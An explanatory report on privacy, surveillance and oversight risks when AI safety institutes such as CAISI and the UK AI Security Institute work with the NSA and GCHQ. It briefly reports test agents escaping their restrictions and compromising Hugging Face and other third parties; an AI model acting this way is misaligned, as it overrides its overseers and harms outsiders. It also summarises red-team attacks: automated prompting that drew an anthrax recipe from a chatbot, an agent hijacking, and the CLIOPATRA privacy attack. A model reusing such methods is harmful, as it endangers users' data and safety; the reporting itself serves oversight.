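# Civil liberties and mission-creep risks of linking AI institutes to intelligence agencies

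## AI institutes, intelligence agencies and the forms their links take

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and several other countries, including Japan, France and Australia, have since set up their own. The British and American institutes are civilian. But intelligence agencies, which collect and analyse information for national security, largely in secret, hold much of the state's expertise on some of the dangers the institutes look for, such as AI that can break into computer networks. The institutes have therefore formed links with those agencies, meaning standing arrangements to share staff, information, facilities or authority.

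### What an AI institute does

Most of the work is testing. The New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described four experts at Britain's institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax as a weapon. The chatbot refused, so the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Testers who play the attacker like this are known as a red team. They pass their findings to the company, which attempts a repair and reports back. Other tests measure what a model can do if it cooperates. In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker usually needs.

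The institutes depend on companies' consent for access to models and information. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the British institute, states that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. Information-sharing was to be voluntary and "subject to existing privacy and data regulation". What companies choose to share can still be very sensitive. Developers often give the American institute versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't tell how much a model knows if it refuses dangerous requests.

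Institutes also publish some of their research. Six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the British institute released its own findings. The institute shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. The New York Times also reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. If so, the institute mostly sees models and test results, and few of a company's internal records. Its founding paper allowed for broader access, including studies of AI's effects on society that would draw on "usage data and incident reporting".

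### What an intelligence agency does, and why its rules differ

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the most relevant American agency here. The NSA (2026) describes its field as cryptology, the making and breaking of codes, and divides its work between cybersecurity and foreign signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. The agency takes in vast amounts of data every day, including intercepted foreign communications, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Its British counterpart, GCHQ, also combines interception with cyber defence, and includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their networks.

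Defence and attack draw on the same knowledge, since an agency that finds a software flaw can repair it at home and exploit it abroad. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), for example, relays officials' account of the NSA using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It also quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying "We want access to all the models". Intelligence agencies, like AI institutes, want access to learn how dangerous a model is, but they are also customers who want to use it.

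Secrecy serves the two kinds of body differently. An intercepted message is useful only while the people sending it believe that nobody else is reading, so an agency that published its methods would lose its sources. A safety test usually gains from publication, because developers can fix the fault and outside researchers can check the method. (There are exceptions. Nobody wants the anthrax recipe in a journal.)

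Civilian departments and intelligence agencies also follow different rules on personal data. A civilian department ordinarily has to tell people why it holds information about them. An agency can hardly do that for people it is watching, so legislatures have written separate laws for intelligence work. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act puts part of the NSA's collection under a court that sits in secret. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act requires judges to approve GCHQ's warrants. The Freedom of Information Act covers the department that houses the institute but not GCHQ. These laws constrain the agencies, and Kosiba said that humans would continue to check the NSA's use of AI against them. But a file can become subject to different constraints when it passes between a department and an agency.

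### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) listed its tasks: standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. The institute was meant to support the department in duties that a presidential order had just assigned to it.

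President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute survived, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new tasks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and coordinate with other agencies, including the Intelligence Community (America's intelligence agencies). It would lead *unclassified* evaluations. The institute has little basis in law, since an announcement created it and a secretary's statement was enough to rename and redirect it.

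The second renaming was more a change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order applies to all executive departments and agencies. By 12 October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The older name, CAISI, is still in use and is the handier label.

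CAISI is still part of NIST and the Commerce Department, though the White House has been taking a larger role in managing it. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage it, and that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials there.

The institute's link with the NSA is older than either renaming. On 20 November 2024, under President Biden, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA among the first members, alongside other parts of the Defense Department, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members were to develop tests together and run joint risk assessments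 and red-team exercises, in subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The institute's main channel to the NSA therefore opened before the change of administration, which is evidence against the view that its turn towards security began with that change.

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with their developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding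 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released to the public.

### The British institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It grew out of a government taskforce on advanced AI. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and promised that it would build on the expertise of the NCSC. It remains a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, and has over 100 technical staff. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory power, but it has far more money. The New York Times put its government backing at £360 million, against about $10 million for CAISI in 2026.

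The institute's ties to the intelligence world are largely through its staff, who come from British intelligence agencies as well as universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ. The institute also works with the national security agencies to identify emerging threats. There is little public information about what the institute and the agencies share, or about how its work with the NCSC runs from day to day.

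### Five degrees of link

Saying that an AI institute "works with" an intelligence agency can mean almost anything, from a shared press release to a shared database, and the risks to civil liberties depend on which. This section distinguishes five degrees of cooperation, in rough order of closeness.

Occasional liaison is the loosest form of link. The institute and the agency meet, comment on each other's drafts or publish together, and each keeps its own files. In October 2026 the NSA joined CAISI and other agencies in issuing ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI system under test does something its user did not intend, such as getting into a computer system without permission. Agencies can write this kind of guidance without information about any individual. TRAINS goes further than liaison because its members have a standing forum and a mandate to test together.

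Seconded or security-cleared staff can link an institute to an agency. A secondee works at the institute while still employed by the agency, and may well return there. Clearance is official vetting that allows someone to see state secrets, so a cleared employee can learn things they are not allowed to share with colleagues. Beaumont is the best-known example of movement between agencies and institutes, but that was a change of employer, and The New York Times describes recruitment from the agencies without mentioning any loan of staff. The distinction matters because a recruit answers only to the institute, whereas a secondee has two employers to satisfy.

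In joint classified testing, institute and agency staff examine a model together under secrecy rules. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 "support testing in classified environments", in NIST's words, and allow evaluators from across government to take part. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further, reporting that the models *will* undergo such tests. No public report describes a particular model that CAISI and the NSA have tested together in a classified setting. The lack of a report is only weak evidence that no such test has happened, since a classified test would leave no public trace.

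Shared data systems would let both bodies search the same store of information. In fusion, the closest form, they pool their data and analyse it together. NIST's public accounts of CAISI describe no such system, so there is no confirmed example of this degree of linkage. The closest American parallel is a clearinghouse for software flaws, which a presidential order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to form with the NSA and other agencies. It handles information about faulty code rather than people, and the order gives CAISI no role in it. In Britain, the Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that the NSA's UK counterparts had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute. The report is second-hand and should be given little weight. Even if it is right, giving an agency access to a model through a civilian institute involves much less integration than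 sharing a database.

The last form is transfer of authority, in which the agency decides and the institute at most advises. In the United States, the same June order, Executive Order 14409, gives the NSA's director the power to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. NIST has only a consultative role in the wider process (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and judges who meets it. "Transfer" is slightly inaccurate here, since CAISI never held this power; the order created it and gave it to the agency.

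It is harder to establish how far the authority reaches in practice. The order rules out compulsory licensing of new models, but VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names no sources for this and does not identify the models.

A government need not go through these degrees in order. The United States has reached the last without any confirmed case of shared data, and an institute could share a database with an agency while keeping every formal decision for itself. The degrees also carry different dangers, and there are three main objections to close links. The first is that information about people that an institute receives for safety testing could pass to an agency and be used for surveillance. This would be a secondary use, meaning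 a use other than the one for which the information was collected. The second is mission creep, in which an institute's work shifts from safety in general towards security in particular without anyone openly deciding that it should. The third is that decisions about AI risk could escape democratic oversight, the power of legislatures, courts, auditors, the press and the public to learn what an agency does and to correct it. This concern grew stronger in June 2026, when a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings. The counter-argument is that a government cannot respond credibly to an AI crisis if the people who best understand codes and cyberattacks see the models late or not at all. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called that situation "insane" in Defense One's *'It would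 be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

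## What developer logs, user data and model telemetry reveal about people

An AI institute can pass on only the information it holds, so the surveillance objection depends first on what developers give it. Developers hold a great deal of information about their users, but published accounts show them giving institutes mostly information about the products themselves. Those accounts are announcements of successful projects, however, and may not list everything the developers shared.

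### What developers give the institutes

Access to a model usually means being able to send it prompts and read its answers. An institute that held the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, could also run the model on its own computers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) both describe giving testers models with safeguards removed, but neither mentions handing over weights. Developers can also withhold access, as Anthropic did with its model Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

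A model reveals little about any particular person, but it occasionally repeats passages of its training data word for word. That data includes public web pages and, depending on users' settings, their chats. A tester using a version without safeguards might therefore obtain an address that the released version would not give.

Among the test results that institutes produce themselves, a score on a hacking test reveals nothing about individuals, but a description of a flaw can help someone reach their data. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and found two vulnerabilities. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, they allowed an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other sites where they had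 logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Until then the finding, which contained no personal data itself, offered a way to reach the data of many people, and an intelligence agency might value that more than any score.

Institutes have also received parts of developer logs, which are a company's internal records of how it trained, tested and ran its models. Anthropic gave government testers details of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and direct access to scores from its classifiers, the automatic filters that rate text for danger. OpenAI let British testers read the written reasoning of its safety monitor, a model that checks conversations for misuse. In a test, that reasoning concerns prompts the testers wrote, but in ordinary use it would paraphrase real users' chats. Logs kept for fixing errors can also contain personal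 material. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, an error log could include whatever the user had typed when the error occurred.

Neither company's account mentions user data. NIST announced that CAISI's May 2026 agreements "support information-sharing" but didn't specify whether that includes information about users. The British institute's founding paper envisaged studies that would draw on usage data. These documents don't show whether either institute receives identifiable user data.

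### What developers hold about people

User data is the most revealing category. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026, version of 18 May) lists prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and data from services that the user connects. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) cites Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, who says that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and that companies may also keep what they infer about a user from the conversation. An agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to passwords, screenshots and private messages, including some from people who have never used the product. OpenAI also uploads the address books of users who choose to connect their contacts, including the details of people without accounts.

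Account identifiers link a chat to a named person. They include names, dates of birth, payment details, and the internet addresses and serial numbers of devices. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that from July 2026 the company may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the checks collect facial geometry. If a filter flags someone, rightly or wrongly, the company may then be able to prove that person's identity unusually well.

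Telemetry, the automatic measurement of a model in use, ranges from harmless to intimate. The number of queries a service handles in an hour identifies no one. But OpenAI also records the time of each user's requests, the features they use and the people they interact with. Even without the text of their chats, such a record could show that someone works nights or has just gone abroad. Similarly, a monthly total of safety-filter alerts shows only how often the filter is triggered, but a single alert linked to an account number is a record of a person's suspected conduct.

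Incident records can expose people who have no connection with the AI company. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* reports that, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and of other third parties. To reconstruct an event like that, an investigator needs to know what commands the agent ran and what they returned, which may include somebody's file. Institutes have an obvious reason to want such records, but there is no public account of either institute receiving raw incident logs containing outsiders' data.

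A company can disclose only what it has kept, and can tie a chat to a user only if it has stored the link between them. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but may keep material from banned accounts for longer. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users let it train on them. Safety work is one reason to keep more, since a company can't investigate a pattern of misuse in records it has erased. These policies apply to consumers, and separate agreements cover business customers' data.

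### Why removing the names does not settle the matter

Companies often describe data as "aggregate", meaning totals or summaries over many people, or as "anonymised" or "de-identified", meaning without names. People's anonymity can depend more on the company's promise not to identify them than on what has been removed from the data. OpenAI promises not to re-identify such information "unless required by law". Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would separate flagged chats from user IDs before using them to train filters, but could reconnect them to enforce its rules. Both companies expected that the data might be traceable to a person. Their promises would not automatically bind an institute or agency that received a copy.

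Researchers have known for decades that a few details can single out a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites classic findings that ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans, and that four time-stamped locations were enough for 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. Those methods needed structured data, whereas Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used large language models (LLMs) to do the same with ordinary prose.

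Researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who advertise their identity are easier to find than people who hide it, so the success rate for the average anonymous account is probably lower. The low cost is more worrying than the success rate, because the expense of a skilled investigator's time was the main protection for such accounts.

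A second case involved partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews that mentioned published work and matched six to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The reply is fair on consent, but the experiment still shows that partial redaction may hide little.

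Totals can still reveal information about people in small groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by the user's frustration. If the published table shows 70% "low" and 29% "medium" but leaves out "high" because the number is too small, anyone can work out that one conversation was "high". A finding about a recognisable group, such as one congregation, can also be applied to all its members. How small is too small depends on the subject. The appendix argues that narrowing a set to twenty people who like swimming does little harm, but narrowing it to twenty who want advice on ending a relationship might do a lot.

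### Studying AI use without reading the chats

Developers can report how people use AI without handing over any conversations. The best-documented tool for this is the one that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, built at Anthropic, and which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
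2. Software groups similar answers, so that requests for help with tax returns, for example, end up together.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again under instructions to omit private details.
5. A further model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
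6. Analysts see the surviving summaries and the size of each group, but no conversations.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a trial on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final output. They counted even information that pointed to a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private. The tool also helped with safety work by exposing a network of automated accounts producing spam and showing where Anthropic's filters were raising too many alarms or too few. An institute could learn a lot from findings like these without receiving anyone's name.

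But Clio does not mathematically guarantee privacy. The strongest such guarantee, differential privacy, comes from adding calculated noise so that the output would be almost the same whether or not any one person's data was included. Tamkin and colleagues judged this hard to apply to written summaries, so they combined several imperfect safeguards.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could get through all the barriers at once. They ran a local copy of Clio on a mixture of real public chats and artificial medical ones. The hypothetical attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats designed to be grouped with the target's and draw private details into the summary. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker was almost never wrong when claiming success. The attack reached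 fewer people as the total number of chats grew. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

Anthropic considers this attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the attacker would have to plant chats without knowing a study's period or questions, and the chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. The company had specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks attacking the summaries from a 2026 pilot, in which three outside research groups studied Claude's users. The specialists identified no one, though they linked one group of chats to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't test their attack, and that involving outside researchers in such studies creates potential attackers with both inside knowledge and a motive.

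Anthropic's threat model for Clio, its system for summarizing user chats, assumes an outsider who uses publicly available resources. An intelligence agency is more capable because it also has private records to compare with Clio's output, so an audit that finds the summaries safe from such an outsider is weaker evidence that they are safe from an agency. Even so, the summaries would be a poor tool for watching a particular person. The practical benefit of a system like Clio is that an institute relying on it would hold no chats to pass on.

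The summaries can still mislead. Anthropic warns that they sometimes "assume the worst" about users, partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

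### When is a transfer of information appropriate?

Whether it is wrong to pass on a record depends on more than whether the record could identify someone. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a test called contextual integrity. It describes any movement of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. Each social setting has expectations about all five. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but would feel betrayed if the doctor told the patient's employer, although only the recipient has changed. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a breach of these expectations can be justified, but only by the values and purposes of the setting.

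The table applies the five features to three imagined transfers to an intelligence agency by way of an AI institute.

| | Test score | Alert about a named user | Log of an agent that entered a hospital system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Institute | Developer, then institute | Developer, then institute |
| Recipient | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Subject | A model | The user | Patients and hospital staff |
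| Type of information | Performance on a hacking test | Suspected misuse and the chat behind it | Commands, passwords and medical records |
| Original terms | Voluntary safety testing | A chatbot's privacy policy | Medical confidentiality |

The score doesn't raise a privacy problem because it isn't about a person. A developer might still object that it agreed to testing to fix its model, while the agency wants to know how useful the model would be for attacking someone else's network. That objection is serious, but it concerns trust between companies and government, not privacy. Privacy would become a concern if the file included real users' prompts as test material.

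OpenAI tells users that it monitors content for misuse, so it can reasonably review the alert and perhaps close the account. The institute might then want a sample of alerts to check whether the filter works. It needs the text and the filter's result for this, but not the users' names, so including them would already exceed the purpose. If the named alert is then passed to an intelligence agency, a record meant for improving a filter becomes a reason to suspect a person.

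There are emergencies in which most people would want the authorities to know. Abdalla describes an American child-safety case in which investigators sought the identity of a ChatGPT user from particular prompts, which the user had shared with an undercover officer. The request was narrow and helped to solve the case. But it began with evidence of a crime and went to the company that held the records, with no need for a safety institute in between. (The legal powers behind such requests are a separate matter.)

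The hospital log is the hardest of the three cases because investigators need it, but the patients agreed to share their information only with the hospital. The agent broke those terms by reading it, and sending the whole log to an institute and then to an agency would break them twice more. Still, somebody has to find out how the agent got in, and cyber-defence specialists may well be the best people to do it. The developer can resolve much of this conflict by dividing the log. The specialists need the commands, the times and the weakness that the agent used. The hospital needs to know which records the agent opened or altered, so that it can warn patients and correct their files. Any passwords in the log need changing before the developer shares it. If the investigators later can't explain the attack without a particular record, they can ask the hospital for that one.

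Nissenbaum's test works best where expectations are old and widely shared, as in medicine. People have confided in chatbots for only a few years, and few read privacy policies. A government could also try to change expectations by announcing that it will share more. The test therefore can't settle every case, but it requires anyone proposing a transfer to identify the recipient and the purpose, which a phrase like "information-sharing" doesn't specify.

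### How many alerts would be false?

A false alert does more harm when it names someone, and most alerts about rare dangers are false. Suppose a billion people use AI systems, one in ten million of them is a real threat, and a filter catches 99% of the threats but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any company's filter.

If one in ten million people is a real threat, a population of one billion contains 100 threats, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,999,900 harmless people, or about a million. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is 99 ÷ 1,000,099, or roughly one in 10,000. Almost all the flags are false alarms, even though the filter is right about 99.9% of harmless people, because harmless people outnumber threats by about ten million to one.

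A human reviewer who then reads every flagged chat might recognise 95% of the real threats and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms. A more careful reviewer might wrongly confirm only 0.1%.

| Stage | Real threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| After review, 1% error | about 94 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 107 |
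| After review, 0.1% error | about 94 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

Review helps a great deal, but more than 99% of the people left on the list after the ordinary reviewer's work are still harmless. The reviewer also misses five of the threats that the filter caught. At five minutes a chat, the review would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for some 46 people, and strangers would read the private conversations of a million harmless users. The real results might be worse, because the calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, when both could wrongly flag, for example, a thriller writer's questions about poison.

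A filter's alerts are more reliable when earlier evidence has narrowed the search from a billion people to a smaller group. Suppose a developer has evidence pointing to a million accounts, of which one in a thousand is a real threat. The same filter would flag 990 real threats and 999 harmless people, so about half of those flagged would be real threats. The improvement comes entirely from the earlier evidence, which an agency would not have if it simply received every alert.

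## Could an institute become a route to surveillance?

The fear that AI safety testing could feed surveillance rests on four claims, and all of them have to be true:

1. An AI institute obtains information about identifiable people.
2. The institute may pass that information to an intelligence agency.
3. The agency may keep it, search it and use it for purposes other than safety.
4. Existing checks would not stop misuse.

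In their public accounts of the institutes' work, NIST, Anthropic and OpenAI mention no transfer of personal data to an intelligence agency. Those accounts may be incomplete, so the argument is about what laws and incentives would allow.

### Does an institute obtain information about people?

The published evidence points to very little surveillance through AI institutes. The case for expecting more rests mainly on what developers might share after incidents. For example, after an AI agent has broken into somebody's systems, a developer anxious to look helpful may quickly send an institute the full log with little editing.

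The best objection is that an American law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, forbids companies that carry or store communications for the public to volunteer their customers' messages or account records to the government. That includes NIST as well as the NSA. The Act's exceptions include consent, emergencies and steps a company must take to protect its own service. A developer that sent CAISI a batch of chats with users' names attached, to help tune a filter, would have to fit one of them. It might argue that users consented when they accepted its privacy policy, or that the Act, which Congress wrote with email and rented computing in mind, doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot.

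The Act makes an open, routine flow of user data to CAISI unlikely. It gives less protection to outsiders whose records appear in an incident log, because they were never the developer's customers.

### May the institute pass it on?

In Britain the answer is mostly yes. Under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, "a person may disclose information to any of the intelligence services" (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) for the purposes of any of their functions. Such a disclosure breaches neither a duty of confidence nor "any other restriction on the disclosure of information (however imposed)". A developer that gave the institute a log under a confidentiality agreement would therefore find it hard to object if the institute passed the log to GCHQ.

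Guidance from another civilian body suggests that sharing information with an intelligence agency takes little formality. The *Information Disclosure Guide* of HMRC, the British tax authority, says staff can hand over what an agency has requested on "a basic explanation" of why the agency needs it.

The best objection is that section 20 stops section 19 from permitting any disclosure that breaches data protection law or that the main parts of the Investigatory Powers Act prohibit. Data protection law normally requires an organisation to share only the data its purpose requires, and not to use data for new purposes incompatible with the original one. But the Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation set aside many of these duties where national security requires it, so the protection is weakest when the recipient is an intelligence agency. The institute would still have to justify the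 exemption for the particular transfer. It could also refuse, since section 19 permits disclosure but doesn't require it.

The United States has no close equivalent of section 19 for a body like CAISI. The main general rule is the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars one federal agency from giving another a record about a person without that person's consent, subject to a dozen exceptions. The broadest covers any "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with its reason for collecting the record. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and only records that an agency retrieves by name or some other identifier. If CAISI filed its incident logs by date, a hospital patient named in one would probably have no claim. Federal policy is also moving towards sharing. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to exchanging unclassified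 records, with the stated aim of finding fraud and waste.

### What may the agency do with it?

Section 19 of the British Act allows secondary use. An intelligence service that obtains information in connection with one of its functions may use it for any of the others. Suppose GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre received a log to find out how an AI agent had broken into a company. GCHQ could lawfully use the same log to help decide whose communications to intercept, provided that this served national security or another of its statutory purposes.

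GCHQ's director still has a statutory duty, preserved by section 20, to ensure that the agency obtains only what its functions require. The Investigatory Powers Act sets a stricter limit on large datasets. If most of the people in a dataset are of no intelligence interest, the agency generally needs a warrant approved by a judge to keep and examine it. A month of alerts from a chatbot's safety filter would probably count as such a dataset, but a list of twenty flagged accounts might not.

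In the United States, the rules depend on how the information arrived. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs a large surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must approve the programme's procedures for handling and searching Americans' information. When a civilian colleague hands over a file, there is no court approval, and the main rules come from Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order, and from procedures approved by the attorney general.

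Those procedures generally give a defence intelligence agency such as the NSA up to five years, and sometimes longer, to decide whether information about an American meets the standard for permanent retention. A 2014 statute sets a similar five-year default limit on keeping communications that an agency acquires without a court order or a party's consent. The agency may keep them longer if it judges them to be foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, or if they are encrypted.

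Searches must serve an authorised purpose, so analysts are not allowed to browse at will, but no judge checks each search. Language models may also blur the line between holding data and searching it. A rule about searches works well when an analyst types in an American's email address, but an analyst who asks a model to summarise suspicious behaviour across a million records could get an American's name back without having typed it. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using large language models in this work erodes the rules that protect Americans.

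### Do the agencies need an institute at all?

The strongest objection to the surveillance argument is that an agency already has several ways to get somebody's data, so it may have little reason to go through a small testing body.

Investigators ordinarily get user data through court orders. In the United States, they normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to read messages, but only a subpoena to get basic account details. In national security cases, the FBI can also demand some account records by letter, without a judge's signature. Investigators can get only what the company has kept. When a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only the time the account was created and the date it last connected, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Chatbot companies usually hold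 far more, because their systems have to read a chat to answer it.

The Stored Communications Act lets a company give messages or records to a government body without any order if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury and that the matter can't wait. The company makes that judgment, and it may wrongly disclose or withhold information, particularly if it relies on a filter whose alerts are mostly false. This emergency exception lets the company call the authorities itself in many of the cases people have in mind when they defend close links, such as a user who seems to be planning an attack.

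Agencies can also buy location histories and browsing records from data brokers, and American agencies maintain that they need no warrant to do so. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA's director confirmed that the agency buys records of internet traffic inside the United States, though not its content. EPIC, a privacy group, calls such warrantless buying the data broker loophole and objects to the government applying AI to what it buys. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to analyze purchased data about Americans. Brokers' data seldom includes the text of a chat, but it can show who uses a chatbot, when and from where.

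### Section 702 and the AI companies

Section 702 reaches further than any of these. It lets the government direct American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When Americans write to a target, the agencies collect those messages too, and the FBI and others can search the collection for information about Americans without a warrant. Even so, Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, whose authors used to work in government, calls the programme historically indispensable to national security.

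The programme collects an American's email when a foreign target is at the other end, but the other party to a chatbot conversation is a machine. If the programme covered chatbots, an American's own chats should therefore stay out of the collection, unless the American shares them with a target or the agency mistakes the American for a foreigner. The programme would still collect anything a target told the chatbot about an American.

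In April 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that the government can direct. The older definition covered telephone companies, email services, providers of computer storage and processing, and other communication services. The new one added any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. An AI developer that stores its users' chats was probably covered by the older definition. The new one removes much of the doubt and also covers a data centre that houses the developer's servers, so the government might not need to approach the developer. A bill now before Congress would narrow the definition again. Directives are secret, so the public can't tell whether any AI developer has received one.

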